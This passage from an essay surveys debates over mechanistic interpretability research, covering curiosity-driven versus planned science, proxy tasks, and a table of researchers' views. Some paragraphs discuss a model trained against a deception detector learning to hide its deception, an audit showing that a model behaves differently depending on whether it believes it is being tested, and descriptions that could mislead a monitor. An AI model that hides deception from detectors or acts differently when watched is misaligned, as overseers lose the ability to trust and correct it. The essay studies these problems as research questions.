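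Another reader offered a better argument for ambitious work than the comparison with debugging. Many practical methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then try to reduce it. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops responding, the model may have become honest or learned to hide its deception from the detector. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the deception would have a better chance of correcting the cause. However, nobody has yet shown that a circuit explanation would succeed in such a case.

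A third reader proposed returning to one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers and then four, which resembles Elhage and colleagues' 2021 plan. ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter network suggests that even the early steps could take a long time.

### Should science have to justify itself in advance?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chose its research. He thought that asking how a project will have an impact, or whether it will be useful within ten years, steers people away from important science, which is often driven by curiosity and has uses that are hard to foresee. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of those theories.

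Ngo later clarified that much of his original comment was about other kinds of AI safety work. His main distinction was between engineering, which tries to make models safer with whatever works, and science, which tries to understand something fundamental about intelligence. He considered mechanistic interpretability one of only about two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good. He also feared that pragmatic interpretability might shift from fixing models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives this worry some support, since it revealed a weakness in Anthropic's tests without fixing the model. But developers also need that kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model.

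Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with seeing many of its points early, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work and that such work could substantially reduce AI risk. Another commenter noted that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried people.

The DeepMind team acknowledges that the most important discoveries may come from undirected exploration, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they think the field already does too much, because many researchers enjoy it most. They recommend setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that can test what the researcher has found.

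Shlegeris has a low opinion of the program, but his microscope remark puts him partly in agreement with Ngo, since both think researchers can demand a practical purpose too early. The Sonnet 4.5 work also came more from curiosity than from planning. According to the DeepMind team, it began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not particularly helpful for finding one.

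The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work this freely because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover. That is a fair caution for most researchers. It also suggests that what the group studied mattered more than having a plan. Similar curiosity led other people to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but that discovery mainly helped interpretability researchers.

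### Two standards in one project

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach for combining two standards of success. A study can teach people something about how a model works, or it can improve a measurable result, such as how often a model deceives its users. The essay warns that projects promising both will in practice have to meet only the second standard. Researchers would then have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with simpler methods that don't require it. The research that survived would be whatever improved the measured result, whether or not anyone understood the model better.

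The essay's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warned that the descriptions could include things the activations don't contain, and that nobody could trace parts of a description back to parts of an activation. Such a tool could be useful for monitoring without giving a mechanistic explanation, but its false descriptions could also mislead a monitor.

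The DeepMind team has a partial answer, since its proxy tasks can test understanding directly, through auditing games or by having a researcher predict how a change to the model will alter its behaviour. But the essay is right that comparisons with simple methods can end a line of research before it has had time to mature. Greenblatt, on the opposite side of the debate, made the related point that without very good benchmarks, it is hard to show that a complicated method does better than a simple one. A method might therefore lose because it is useless, or because the available tasks are too easy to reveal its advantage.

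### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people change direction quietly. He said he had been sceptical for years and had therefore left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. He considered the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship", especially of Olah, for making the approach so dominant.

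If Hendrycks is right, the program's discouraging results were worth less, because people could have reached the same conclusion without several years of work. He acted on his scepticism before most of the small-circuit studies began, but he did so by leaving the subject off a list, which gave no indication of which obstacles researchers would meet. Nanda had not expected backup heads, and Shlegeris was surprised by how poorly familiar explanations scored. In 2021, people could reasonably have expected complete explanations to be hard, and they could still have learned a good deal about why from the studies that followed.

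His point about deference is harder to assess. Respect for Olah may have drawn people to interpretability, as Olah's work on image models drew Nanda. Yet some of the strongest criticism of circuits came from Redwood, which had invested heavily in the same approach and stopped within about a year of starting. Some people in the field were willing to change their minds, although Nanda's team didn't announce a similar change until almost three years later.

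The table compares the main views on the four kinds of payoff. A dash means the person did not address that kind of payoff in their retrospective comments.

| Who | Methods | Evidence about networks | People | Safety use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Causal scrubbing is a sound test that few others adopted | IOI showed that networks are less tidy than hoped | Redwood's staff should have done other work | Test methods on practical problems |
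| Greenblatt | Simple methods often do as well as complicated ones | Papers suggested more understanding than researchers had | – | Shallow understanding has been enough so far |
| Chan | IOI showed that patching can find circuits | The IOI circuit is incomplete, and high scores can mislead | IOI gave the field academic legitimacy | Sentences that fool the model are a welcome first use |
| Nanda, early 2024 | Patching works on far larger models than analysis of weights | Backup and negative heads are important discoveries | IOI helped to build the field and is useful for teaching | Narrow circuits may help to explain failures |
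| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Try the simplest method first | Complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach | Interpretability skills carry over to other safety work | Partial understanding is already useful |
| Gao | Aim for stricter tests of faithfulness | New circuits are far simpler than IOI's | The field should reward rigour | Deep understanding is more likely to apply to future AI |
| Ngo | Follow curiosity as well as plans | – | Planning for impact steers people away from science | Interpretability is one of the few robustly good areas |
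| Hendrycks | – | The disappointing outcome was foreseeable | The field deferred too much to Olah | Other safety problems deserved priority |
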